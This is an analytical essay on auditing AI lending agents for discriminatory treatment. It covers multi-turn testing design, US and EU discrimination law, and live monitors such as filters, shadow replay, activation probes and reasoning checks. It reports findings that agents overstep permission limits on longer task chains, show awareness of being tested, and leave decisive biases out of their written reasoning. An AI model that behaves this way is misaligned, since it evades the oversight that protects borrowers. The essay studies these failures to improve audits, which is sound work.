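A test that uses only first messages can't detect the effect of something the user hasn't mentioned yet. At the time of the 2024 study, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in only about 15% of chats. In the others, it could learn about the user only from the conversation or from other stored details. The simulated users in the study by Kaneko and colleagues kept revealing personal details after the agent's first reply.

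But this is a problem with the choice of messages, and the tester can fix it without adding turns. The borrower could open with "I'm at the mosque every evening until the 20th. Could I postpone this month's payment until then?" If the agent reacts the same way whenever the mosque is mentioned, this message will reveal the difference.

Moving a cue about a protected characteristic forward into a single prompt fails as a fix if the agent's decision depends on when the cue appears. Nobody seems to have tested whether it does, so it is unclear how much this kind of single-turn test misses.

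### The same cue can have different effects

The earlier conversation may determine whether a cue has any effect. In a single-message example from Eloundou and colleagues, a user asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of education and engineering projects depended on the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the mix became the same for both names. Since changing one word removed this effect, three turns of conversation might well remove or create one.

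In AMEL, earlier turns mattered most when the model was close to undecided, although fifty had no more effect than five. A short test message may therefore miss the problem in the deferral agent by making every case look simple. Suppose the agent treats clear cases identically, but grants 60% of borderline requests from choir singers and 50% of those from mosque-goers. If a fifth of real cases in each group are borderline, the overall gap is 2 percentage points. A test with only clear cases would find no gap, however many times the tester ran it.

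The tester can deal with much of this by prefilling the history up to turn 3, including account lookups, and collecting one new reply to the mosque or choir remark. This takes hardly more work than a single-turn test, but the histories need to include awkward cases, such as a payment that arrived a day late.

### The agent gathers different facts

A test that uses a prefilled history can't show how the agent would have shaped the conversation. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on multi-turn interaction, calls such tests static. In an interactive test, the model's reply changes what information it receives later. For example, a clarifying question can bring out a missing fact.

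Suppose the lender disregards a late payment if the bank caused the delay. The bank was at fault for 80% of borrowers with a late payment on their record, but they mention this only if the agent asks. The agent asks 90% of choir singers and 70% of mosque-goers. It then applies the rule perfectly and refuses anyone whose late payment remains unexplained.

The agent will grant deferrals to 72% of the choir singers (0.9 × 0.8) and 56% of the mosque-goers (0.7 × 0.8). A single-turn test that gave the agent each borrower's complete file would find no difference, because the agent decides correctly whenever it has the facts. An auditor who read the refusals one at a time might not notice the difference either, since each refusal follows from the record.

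A static test can still detect the 20-point difference in how often the agent asks, because the tester can count the questions in the agent's next reply. But the size of the harm depends on what borrowers would have answered, and the tester can only learn that by continuing the conversation.

This seems to be the best argument for live tests, though evidence that agents do this to protected groups is limited. AgentFairBench's small test of information requests found no significant difference.

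### Small differences compound

Suppose an agent has to complete five steps to grant a deferral: verify the borrower, look up the account, understand the reason, agree on a date and record the change. If choir singers get through each step 98% of the time, 90.4% of them (0.98⁵) get the deferral. If mosque-goers get through each step 95% of the time, 77.4% of them (0.95⁵) do. A 3-point difference at each step becomes a 13-point difference in the outcome.

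With independent runs, a tester would need about 585 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point gap at one step, but only about 120 pairs of complete conversations to detect the 13-point gap. Each complete conversation has five steps, so the live test in this example requires about the same number of agent replies and takes little extra computing. It also measures the harm that borrowers experience.

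The 13 points depend on some generous assumptions. Borrowers must pass every step, the disadvantage must recur at each one, and failures at different steps must be independent. The table shows how the result changes when these assumptions change.

| Where the 3-point disadvantage applies | Choir singers | Mosque-goers | Gap, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five steps | 90.4% | 77.4% | 13 points |
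| Only the last three steps, after the remark | 90.4% | 82.3% | 8 points |
| Only one step | 90.4% | 87.6% | 3 points |
| All five steps, but the same borrowers fail each time | 98.0% | 95.0% | 3 points |
| All five steps, but everyone can retry each step once | 99.8% | 98.8% | 1 point |

Retrying matters a lot, and real borrowers can often rephrase a request or correct a misunderstanding. A difference in treatment that looks serious at one step could therefore nearly disappear by the end of the conversation, and a single-turn test would then exaggerate the problem.

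No study has measured this kind of compounding for a protected characteristic, and the nearest evidence concerns other failures. In DyMT-ESB, the first biased reply in some conversations came only after turn 5, although the rate of biased replies per turn didn't consistently rise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of its always-on agents, called dots, on chains of related tasks. The limits on what the agent may do often change along the chain without the user saying so. The share of runs flagged for overstepping those limits was 8.6% with chains of seven tasks and 19.7% with chains of twelve.

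If every task carried the same independent risk, the share would have risen to about 14%. Much of the increase could therefore come from more opportunities to fail. The rest may be chance, or the agent may handle boundaries worse as the work goes on.

### Fairness tests in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI now runs a version of its 2024 audit on new models and publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the test. The user first writes a message such as "Hi, I'm Ashley", and the model replies with a stock greeting. The user then makes one request, such as asking for a fairytale. GPT-4o rates whether the replies to typically male and female names differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes.

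OpenAI describes these as multi-turn conversations, but they have little in common with the deferral. The name comes before the request, and the greeting contains nothing that could change the name's effect, so the test is close to a single-turn test with a very short prefilled history. It covers only gender. Because it grades text, it wouldn't detect an agent that wrote equally pleasant replies to two users but opened a fraud review for one of them.

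The test has more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because GPT-4o mini had given biased answers to them. Since these prompts are about ten times harder than ordinary requests, OpenAI divides the score by ten. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI gives these results, where zero means no difference:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0128 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.00997 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 |

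OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 on par with GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.5's score is also within the confidence intervals for the two models in between, so there is no clear trend. The scores aren't comparable with the 2024 rate of under 0.1%, because that rate came from random requests. The test is also better at finding old biases than new ones, because it uses prompts on which an older model was biased.

OpenAI already tests for other risks with methods that would suit a fairness test of agents. To test GPT-6 Astra on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, it uses simulated users that respond to what the model writes, and it grades each of the model's replies. OpenAI says it does this because some problems may emerge only over a long exchange, and because fixed dialogues are a less rigorous test.

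Another test changes the agent's situation partway through a task, for instance by withdrawing permission for something it is doing. Dots responded properly in 45 of 49 such runs. A fairness test could use the same design, but reveal something about the user partway through and keep the agent's instructions the same.

### What single-turn tests do well

Single-turn tests take less work to run than forked conversations. A fork at turn 4 that continues to turn 6 takes nine agent replies, three before the fork and three in each copy, while a single-turn pair takes two. With 7,200 replies, the lender could run 800 forks or 3,600 single-turn pairs. If results vary as much as in the invented deferral test, the lender could reliably detect gaps as small as about 3.1 points with the forks and about 1.4 points with the single-turn pairs. The forks also need someone or something to play the borrower.

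Single-turn tests are also easier to control, because the two prompts differ only in the cue and no simulated borrower can add stereotypes or be unrealistically patient. The tester can use real people's words on a scale that would be impractical with live conversations, as Eloundou and colleagues did. Because the prompts never change, anyone with access to them can repeat the test on the next model and compare the scores.

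Prefilled histories extend these advantages to later turns, and some evidence suggests they work. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI took real conversations between users and GPT-5.5, removed the last reply and had the new model write another. To check the method, it also had GPT-5.5 rewrite its own last replies, then compared how often the real and rewritten replies broke various content rules. The median error was a factor of 1.2, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be about 12 or 8. The test measured rule-breaking rather than differences in how groups of users were treated, and a small difference could be harder to reproduce.

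The method can also include tool use, though less convincingly. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra write a new final turn for 54,218 coding tasks, with another model imitating the tools. When a judge had to tell the real version of a task from the simulated one, it picked the simulated version 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks. The rate was 0.76% in the original tasks, which came from several models.

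The conversation history chosen for a test affects what the result means. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 for safety, it used very long conversations in which earlier models had already behaved badly, to approximate a worst case. A lender that did the same would learn how its agent continues after a prejudiced reply. It would need a representative sample of its own conversations to learn how often mosque-goers get worse treatment in ordinary use.

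Prefilling past the cue is riskier. If the tester also writes the agent's replies at turns 4 and 5, the test will miss any harm from a guarded reply or a request for pay stubs.

### Choosing between them

A single message is enough when the agent makes its decision in one step from a complete file, as the systems in Priest's study of complaints did. It is also enough for checking whether a new version of a model responds differently to names. The choice for the deferral agent depends on what the lender wants to know:

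| Question | Cheapest adequate test |
|---|---|
| Does the name on the account change the first reply? | One message |
| Does the mosque remark change the next reply after the agent has confirmed eligibility? | Prefilled history and one new reply |
| Does the remark change which tool the agent calls next? | Prefilled history with a working copy of the account system |
| Does the remark change what the agent learns, and therefore its decision? | Live conversation |
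| Do more mosque-goers give up, or need more turns to get the same deferral? | Live conversation, with real people for at least a sample |

Single-turn tests take less work than live conversations, so it would be sensible to start with them for many cues and save live conversations for the cues and decisions that matter most. If a well-controlled single-turn test finds that the agent refuses mosque-goers more often, the lender already has a problem to fix and doesn't need a live test to confirm it. If the test finds no gap, the lender has learned only about that reply and should still run some live conversations before concluding that the agent treats both groups equally. Those conversations should include some cues that had no effect in the single-turn tests, since these cues may still change the agent's later questions.

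## Which differences are discrimination and which are legitimate tailoring?

If the lender's live conversations show that the agent behaves differently after some personal remarks, the lender still needs a standard for deciding which differences are wrong. A matched pair can show that a remark about blindness changed the agent's next step, but that step might have been opening a fraud review or sending a form that the borrower's screen reader can read. An agent that treated both borrowers identically could send the blind one a scanned page they couldn't use.

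### Three remarks at turn 4

The mosque remark is the simplest case. Evening prayers have no bearing on the borrower's eligibility, and the agent needs only the date from the message. It should therefore reach the same decision, ask for the same documents and offer the same number of days as it would for a choir singer.

Now suppose the borrower says that a hand tremor makes typing slow, and asks the agent not to close the request after two minutes without a reply. The agent should allow the extra time, because otherwise the borrower will lose the deferral to a time limit unrelated to eligibility. The tremor still shouldn't affect the decision on the deferral. A tester who counted every difference as bias would penalize the agent for allowing the extra time.

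In a third version, the borrower apologizes for asking so many questions and mentions being autistic. The agent could switch from its usual paragraphs to a short list of literal steps. Some autistic borrowers would welcome this and others would feel patronized, and the agent can't tell from the remark how this borrower would react. The information is relevant only if the borrower wants the agent to use it.

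### Advice to autistic users

In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), Wohn, Çarık and colleagues tested how models respond to that third kind of remark. They took 12 stereotypes about autistic people and wrote an everyday dilemma for each, such as whether to join coworkers for drinks or go home and rest. Six models expanded these into 120 scenarios per stereotype, then chose between the two options with and without a statement that the user was autistic. To check that the scenarios were sensitive to the stereotyped trait, the researchers also tested prompts in which the user claimed the trait or its opposite ("I have poor social skills" or "I have good social skills"). They collected 345,000 replies in total.

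Disclosing autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, mostly toward caution. The models more often told autistic users to decline invitations, avoid confrontations, stick with familiar choices and stay home instead of going on a date. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining a social invitation 74.4% of the time after disclosure and 15.5% without it. Averaged over the six models, disclosure made that advice about 2.4 times as likely. Disclosure had little effect in scenarios about honesty, meanness or low intelligence.

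Stating the stereotyped trait and disclosing autism often had large effects on the advice in different scenarios, with an average correlation between 0.01 and 0.33 depending on the model, so the models weren't simply treating "autistic" as another word for the trait. Some of the shift may also come from disclosing anything personal, because the comparison prompts left out the statement about autism without replacing it with another. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

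Wohn and colleagues then showed examples to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about them. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, while another thought the same kind of advice made sense. One appreciated the caution because it might prevent burnout. Another said the advice kept you safe but didn't help you be yourself. Some found the tailoring helpful in one situation and paternalistic in another. Even so, most said they would tell a model about their autism when asking for advice, and only one said they wouldn't.

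Eleven people are enough to show that no single adjustment suits every autistic user, but too few to establish what most want. Wohn and colleagues suggest giving users control, using five conditions for consent from earlier work on online interaction. Users should share information about their autism voluntarily, know how it will affect the replies, and be able to withdraw it later. They should also be able to specify what they need, and none of this should take much effort. The last two conditions conflict, because a borrower who has to answer six questions about autism before getting a deferral gains control only through considerable effort.

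### When identity becomes the explanation

*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* compared ChatGPT 5.3's replies to three versions of 50 real mental-health questions: the original, one that began by saying the user was straight, and one that began by saying the user had an LGBTQIA+ identity. The researchers ran each version three times and counted a behavior if it appeared in any run. ChatGPT mentioned the user's identity for 39 of the 50 LGBTQIA+ versions and two of the straight ones. The researchers judged the focus on identity unnecessary in nine LGBTQIA+ cases and no straight ones.

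By the researchers' judgment, the mention of identity was not excessive in at least 30 of the 39 cases. In the troubling replies, ChatGPT invented a connection between the user's identity and their concern. For example, a man who was depressed because of chronic pain had also said he was gay, and ChatGPT told him not to isolate himself, "especially as a gay man". The researchers propose that an identity should influence the reply only when it is clearly connected to the user's concern, and that the model should treat comparable disclosures the same way. Their coders could see the identities in the replies, so expectations may have affected the counts, but a difference of 39 to two is too large for that to explain most of it.

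*CompAIssionate Other* measured how often models invent a connection between a user's identity and their distress. In one example, a user recovering from surgery worried about rent and a relationship. The model mentioned financial worries when the user was White, but used nearly the same sentence to blame immigration status when the user was an immigrant. On one collection of posts about self-harm, Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed distress to a marginalized identity in 8.7% of replies and to a majority identity in 0.3%. Phi-4-mini almost never did this. An unsupported explanation may be true, as the study acknowledges, but the user hadn't given it.

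The study distinguishes between acknowledging an identity, exploring whether it matters, and asserting that it does. In the deferral conversation, the agent acknowledges what the borrower said if it confirms the 20th "so it's after your evening prayers." It explores whether the identity matters if it asks whether any other dates are difficult. If it tells the borrower that religious donations must be straining their budget, it asserts something the borrower never mentioned, and if it then asks for a list of donations, it turns that assertion into an extra requirement.

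The prompt written with a clinician removed most of these attributions, but it had the drawback of making the models engage less with identity in general. Without that prompt, 15% to 28% of replies to LGBTQ+ users included a resource meant for them, usually a helpline, and some users would want that.

### Legal tests in the United States

US law covers decisions more clearly than how an agent talks to people. In lending, the CFPB regulation makes it unlawful to treat applicants differently on a prohibited basis if the creditor has no legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason or if its stated reason is a pretext. Suppose an agent asks a Muslim borrower for pay stubs, and the lender cites a recent late payment. That reason could be legitimate if the agent asks everyone with a late payment, but not if it doesn't ask choir singers with identical accounts.

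According to the commentary in the CFPB rule, credit scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively, but disparate treatment could occur when a creditor combines such a system with individual discretion. The deferral agent similarly combines a fixed eligibility rule with discretion over questions, documents and the number of days to offer.

If the loan is a mortgage, the Fair Housing Act also applies. Its definition of discrimination includes refusing a reasonable accommodation that a disabled person needs to have an equal opportunity to use and enjoy a home. For other loans, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires banks open to the public to make reasonable modifications to their practices, which could include a longer time limit. Courts disagree about how far that duty extends to businesses that operate only online.

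In employment cases, plaintiffs without direct evidence usually rely on the three steps from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The worker presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer states a legitimate reason, and the worker tries to show that the reason is a pretext. Under Title VII, the main federal employment discrimination law, a worker can also prove a violation by showing that race, color, religion, sex or national origin was one motivating factor among several. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described a stricter test of causation, which changes one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes, much like a matched pair.

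### Intent without a person

Courts call disparate treatment intentional discrimination, but the law doesn't require conscious intent. *Fair Lending*, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explains that courts regard the treatment as intentional because no credible, nondiscriminatory reason explains the difference. This standard can be applied to a language model without settling whether the model intends anything.

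The lender could reply that it never wanted the agent to react to religion. That argument seems reasonable when the lender first discovers the gap, but much weaker if it keeps using the same agent for another year. This is a prediction, because US courts have had little opportunity to decide how intent applies to a model's reaction to a passing remark.

The agent's own explanation deserves little weight, because a plausible explanation can make a difference in treatment look acceptable even when it isn't the cause. One participant in the autism study assumed a model's cautious advice was condescending, then softened after reading the model's stated concern for the user's comfort. Others also judged the advice more favorably when it came with reasons.

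Test results are also better evidence of a pattern than of what happened to one person. In the invented deferral test, the choir singer did better in 28 pairs and the mosque-goer did better in 12. If chance produced about 12 of the differences in each direction, about 16 of the 28 mosque-goers who did worse lost their deferrals because of the remark. We can't tell from the totals which 16, so a borrower who sued would need more evidence about their own conversation.

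### What regulators enforce now

The new CFPB rule leaves the ban on disparate treatment in place, but it narrows what counts as discrimination through a proxy. Under the CFPB commentary, a neutral criterion violates the Equal Credit Opportunity Act only when someone designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic. If the agent learned to distrust anyone who is unavailable in the evenings, that would affect many observant Muslims, but it would probably be lawful under the commentary if nobody intended to disadvantage them.

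According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau told Congress before the rule took effect that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. An agent that asks some borrowers for more documents than others will rarely produce such evidence.

Two civil rights and community development groups sued in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organization representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* identifies this as the second challenge. Federal agencies' public guidance is also inconsistent, because the OCC page still described unjustified disparate impact as a violation of both the credit and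 housing statutes in September 2026.

Disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act and many state lending laws, according to the law-firm blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026). In 2026, the US housing department proposed removing its disparate-impact rule, and the proposal was not final when Samad and colleagues described it. Even if finalized, it can't by itself overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision recognizing those claims. Title VII still allows disparate-impact claims in employment, although the federal agency that enforces it stopped pursuing them in 2025.

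State laws on AI discrimination differ. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. An Illinois law that took effect the same day covers employers whose AI has a discriminatory effect. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that included lending, then postponed it before it took effect. An agent that is acceptable in one state may not be acceptable in another, so a company that operates in several should check the current text of these laws, which legislators have been revising.

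### Direct discrimination in the European Union

The EU concept closest to disparate treatment is direct discrimination. Under the EU's 2000 directive on racial equality, it occurs when someone is treated less favorably, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than another person "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. The comparison can be hypothetical, and a fork provides almost exactly this comparison. The victim doesn't have to prove intent.

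Under EU law, a business reason generally can't justify direct discrimination unless the legislation provides an exception. It can justify indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, if the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

The mosque-goer's protection depends on which directive applies. The racial equality directive covers goods and services, including credit, but a separate directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only employment. Many member states go further in their own laws. A newer consumer credit directive forbids discrimination on a longer list of grounds, including religion, in the conditions for being granted credit. Member states were due to apply it from November 20, 2026. It is less clear whether it covers a deferral on an existing loan.

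The EU AI Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and sets requirements for their data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. An agent that only schedules deferrals might fall outside that category. These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, possibly until December 2027, so the timetable may have changed. The existing ban on direct discrimination applies regardless of these dates.

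### Should the agent ignore identity?

One approach is to make the agent ignore protected characteristics. *A Recipe For Building a Compliant Real Estate Chatbot* (Madani, Bagalkotkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to do this for the property company Zillow. In the paper's example, a Christian asks for neighborhoods near the beach that fit their religious beliefs. GPT-4o lists areas with churches, while the Zillow model responds that it can't recommend neighborhoods based on religion and suggests places near the beach.

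Ignoring identity prevents some harm. When Samad and colleagues added homebuyers' preferences to their prompts, the number of models that steered buyers by race usually increased. Samad and colleagues suggest that models may interpret the same preference differently depending on the buyer's race, which would be harder without information about race. Ignoring identity is also easy to explain to staff and regulators. The CFPB makes a related argument against disparate-impact liability, saying it could lead creditors to consider protected characteristics when they design their policies.

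But the Zillow model also refused to use information that the buyer had volunteered for that purpose. A strict version of the policy would deny the slow typist extra time. Even the credit regulation allows some use of identity, since creditors may favor elderly applicants. It also generally lets them consider any information they have obtained, as long as they don't use it to discriminate.

Ignoring stated identity also leaves proxies such as names, dialect and topics of conversation. Commenters on the CFPB's proposal argued that disparate-impact claims are especially important for catching discrimination in complex AI systems. Answers given when identity is unstated may not be neutral either. Samad and colleagues describe an earlier audit in which GPT-4's housing recommendations for buyers of unstated race most closely resembled those for White buyers. A lender that knows nothing about its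 borrowers' identities will also struggle to check for gaps between groups, although the law limits what information it may collect.

How well blindness works depends on where the information is. Blocking access to financial data nearly eliminated the price gap in the flight experiment, because the agents had to look up the user's wealth. But the borrower mentions the mosque in the same sentence as the requested date, so the agent can't read one without the other. One compromise is to let the agent hold the conversation but have separate software decide on the deferral from only the account record and the requested date. The software wouldn't see the mention of the mosque, and the agent could still give the slow typist more time. This wouldn't protect borrowers if the agent asked one group better questions and so gave the software more complete records for that group.

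### A rule for the deferral agent

The lender could adopt the following rule:

1. Decide the request as if the borrower had not mentioned the characteristic. The decision, the number of days, the fees and the required documents should match those for any borrower with the same relevant facts.
2. If the borrower asks for an adjustment because of a disability, or the law requires one, make that adjustment and leave everything else the same.
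3. If the characteristic might only affect how the agent should communicate, offer a choice and wait for the borrower to accept. Never use it to override what the borrower has asked for.
4. Don't reuse the information for another purpose or in a later conversation without permission.

| Remark | What may change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings at the mosque | Only the date, which a choir singer could also request | Decision, days offered, documents, tools and helpfulness |
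| Hand tremor | The time limit | Decision, days offered and documents |
| Autism | The format, if the borrower accepts the offer | Decision, days offered, documents and the information provided |

The third step would rule out recommending expensive flights to wealthy people who asked for the cheapest, whether or not wealth is a legally protected characteristic. The table also gives the tester an expected result for each outcome. For instance, after the tremor remark, an agent should fail the test if it doesn't extend the time limit or if it grants fewer deferrals.

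Some cases remain difficult. For example, a borrower who mentions maternity leave reveals information about both her sex and her income. If the lender's rule depends on income, the fairest comparison is probably with someone on another kind of leave with the same pay and return date, but there may be no close equivalent.

The borrower with the tremor might also never ask for more time. Offering it could seem presumptuous, but without it they could lose the deferral. Giving everyone ten minutes would solve this problem, though other adjustments are too expensive to offer to everyone.

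Greetings are harder to judge. Suppose the agent wishes the mosque-goer a blessed Ramadan, then grants the same deferral on the same terms. One borrower may appreciate the greeting, while another may wonder why their lender is tracking their religion. Under the rule, the agent would ask first, but asking would be more awkward here than either giving the greeting or leaving it out.

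## What can a monitor detect while a conversation is running?

Under the rule for the deferral agent, a mosque-goer should get the same decision as any other borrower with the same relevant facts. A tester can check this by running two versions of the conversation, but a live monitor (software that checks a conversation while there is still time to stop the agent) has only the current one.

A monitor can scan the text for offensive content, examine the model's internals, read the agent's stated reasons, or construct a version of the conversation with a user's remark removed or changed. Only the last method directly tests whether the remark affected how the agent treated the user, but it also takes the most computation.

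### Content filters

A content filter is usually a small model that scores text for hate speech, threats and similar material. It runs alongside the agent and blocks any message that scores above a threshold. This takes little compute, because it adds only one pass by a small model per message.

To test what a filter would block, Hida and colleagues ran ShieldGemma on finished conversations from DyMT-ESB, their benchmark in which a simulated user steers the conversation towards a stereotype. ShieldGemma scored every user message and every reply from 0 to 1. If either the message or the reply in a turn scored 0.5 or more, that turn and all later ones counted as blocked.

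The filter stopped most of the scripted conversations from FairMT-Bench by turn 5. It stopped fewer of the DyMT-ESB conversations and let some biased replies through, probably because these conversations contained little openly hostile language. Their user messages had average scores of 0.13 to 0.15, compared with 0.54 and 0.65 for the two most hostile FairMT-Bench tasks. The models' replies averaged 0.05 to 0.10.

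The deferral agent's replies would probably look even more innocent. Suppose it writes, "I can't approve this without two recent pay stubs." That request is proper if the lender requires pay stubs from everyone, but discriminatory if the agent asks only mosque-goers for them. Even a perfect filter would miss the discriminatory request, because the wording is the same in both cases.

### Shadow replay

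In a shadow replay, the monitor pauses the agent just before a decision takes effect and copies the conversation. In the copy, it replaces the mosque remark with the choir remark, then runs a fresh copy of the agent several times to see what it decides. It also reruns the original version several times and compares the results. The copies of the agent use a dummy account so they can't open a real fraud review. This is an untested proposal as a live monitor for agents, but researchers have tested its central step.

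*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 on 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Each case came in eight combinations of race and gender, plus a blinded version with neither. Adding race and gender moved the log odds of "yes" by an average of 1.34 for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. A shift of 1.34 would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 79%. The blinded version also changed the pronouns to "they", so rewording may explain some of the shift, but both models also systematically favored some groups.

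Telling the models to ignore race and gender reduced some of the group differences, but it moved individual answers further from those given to the redacted case, raising the average distance to 2.49 for Qwen and 4.64 for GPT-4.1. Showing a model the redacted case in the same conversation and asking it to forget the original also left its answers further away. The models came much closer when they were given a fresh copy's answer to the redacted case. They mostly adopted that answer, and no significant race or gender bias remained. Asking the agent to imagine the redacted version therefore doesn't work, and a monitor has to run that version in a clean session.

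Removing a cue completely is hard. When the models wrote the redactions, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of them, and Qwen in 65% to 78%. In the deferral conversation, the monitor would also have to edit the agent's reply if it repeated "after evening prayers". Mayilvaghanan and colleagues edited stored call-center transcripts in this way, replacing names and swapping words such as "sir" and "ma'am". Dialect appears in every message, so the monitor would have to rewrite the whole conversation to remove it and might change its meaning.

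The monitor also has to keep whatever the decision depends on. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, removes patients' names and gender from its blinded cases but keeps their age. It also excludes pregnancy-related cases from its gender swaps. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) uses a prompt to check whether removing each identity term would change the facts or rules needed for a correct answer. By that standard, the monitor can remove the mention of the mosque, but it has to keep the mention of the hand tremor when the agent is deciding whether to close a request for inactivity.

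### How many reruns?

A single rerun is weak evidence that the remark caused a refusal. An agent that sometimes refuses eligible borrowers at random will usually grant a refused request on the second try, whether or not the remark has changed. The monitor has to run both versions repeatedly to separate the remark's effect from random variation.

The table shows roughly how many reruns of each version give an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level.

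| Chance of a grant, choir | Chance of a grant, mosque | Reruns of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 15 |
| 90% | 70% | 60 |
| 82% | 78% | 1,600 |

So a shadow replay can detect a remark that drastically lowers one borrower's chances, but it can't realistically detect the 4-point gap from the invented deferral test, at least in a single conversation. Rerunning each version just 15 times adds 30 decisions to a conversation in which the agent otherwise writes six replies. The reruns can happen at the same time, so they mostly add computation rather than delay.

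False alarms are a problem even when the effects are large. Suppose the remark drastically changes 100 of 10,000 decisions and has no effect on the rest. The monitor would catch about 80 of the 100, but at the 5% level it would also raise about 495 false alarms, so only one alarm in seven would be genuine. A stricter threshold would improve that ratio but require more reruns.

The lender could save money by replaying only refusals and other unfavorable decisions. If the decision is a single word and the lender can see the model's probabilities, it can read the chance of a grant from them, as Christian and Mazor did, instead of estimating it from many runs. This method is less useful for an agent that reasons or calls tools before deciding, since those steps vary between runs.

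### When the facts are already different

A shadow replay of the decision also misses harm that happened earlier in the conversation. In the late-payment example, the agent asked 90% of choir singers but only 70% of mosque-goers for an explanation, so fewer mosque-goers got to say that the bank was at fault.

Suppose the agent hasn't asked this borrower about the late payment and is about to refuse the deferral at turn 6. The monitor changes the mosque to a choir in the transcript and reruns turn 6 ten times. The late payment is still unexplained in every copy, so the agent correctly applies the rule and refuses the deferral all ten times. The monitor finds no difference and allows the refusal.

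The monitor could instead start at turn 4 and compare the agent's next question or tool call after every message. That would reveal the difference in how often the agent asks about the late payment, but detecting a gap between 90% and 70% takes about 60 reruns of each version at every turn the monitor checks. Starting at turn 5 would be too late if the agent's reply at turn 4 was already guarded, because both copies would contain that reply. And once a copy asks a question that the real agent didn't, the monitor would need a simulated borrower to answer it, with the problems that brings, because the real borrower is still waiting for a reply.

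### Reading internal states

If the lender has access to the model's activations, a monitor could use a probe to check whether they contain information about the borrower's race or religion. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, show why this would be a poor way to detect disparate treatment. They gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 matched pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name suggested a Black or a White person. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favoring the White name and 10 the Black one.

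Inside the model, however, the average difference in activations between the two sets of applications grew from layer to layer, then nearly vanished in the last one. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers amplified it. For 32 approved applicants with White names, they pushed the activations towards the pattern for Black names. In some of the middle layers, a push 40 times the size of the average difference turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Pushing approved applicants with Black names the other way had little effect. In Qwen2.5 14B, the applicants with Black names were more sensitive.

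As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with differences between names associated with the same race. These flipped far fewer decisions, but they were also much smaller, so the control doesn't fully separate the effect of the push's meaning from the effect of its strength.

The experiment shows that the model can use the racial signal if someone amplifies it. At its natural strength, the signal made almost no difference to the decisions. A probe that detected it would probably flag most applications, even though changing the name changed the decision in only 1.5% of pairs and favored neither group overall. A probe would be even less useful in the deferral conversation, because the borrower has said they go to a mosque and the activations very likely reflect that.

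Tripathy and Buckmann recommend testing internal states alongside outputs. This seems reasonable before release, when a lender wants to know how fragile equal treatment is. For live monitoring, it might be better to remove the signal for religion from the activations and rerun the decision. This would be a shadow replay inside the model, and it might work for dialect, which is hard to edit out of the text. However, it is untested as a monitor, and earlier attempts to remove such signals from film recommendations had mixed results.

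A trained probe takes very little computing to run, but many companies rent their models and can't see the activations. The probe would also produce a running guess about every borrower's race or religion, which a lender may not want in its records.

### Checking the agent's reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A second model can read this text and raise an alarm if it cites a protected characteristic as a reason for the decision. This takes one extra model call and would catch an agent whose reasoning openly counted the mosque against the borrower. But models often leave things that influenced them out of their written reasoning.

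Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such omissions in seven models that decided on job candidates, loans and university applicants. They changed one characteristic at a time and checked whether the decision changed and whether the reasoning mentioned that characteristic. On 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from majority religions. When changing the religion changed the decision, the reasoning mentioned religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, the model treated the ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other.

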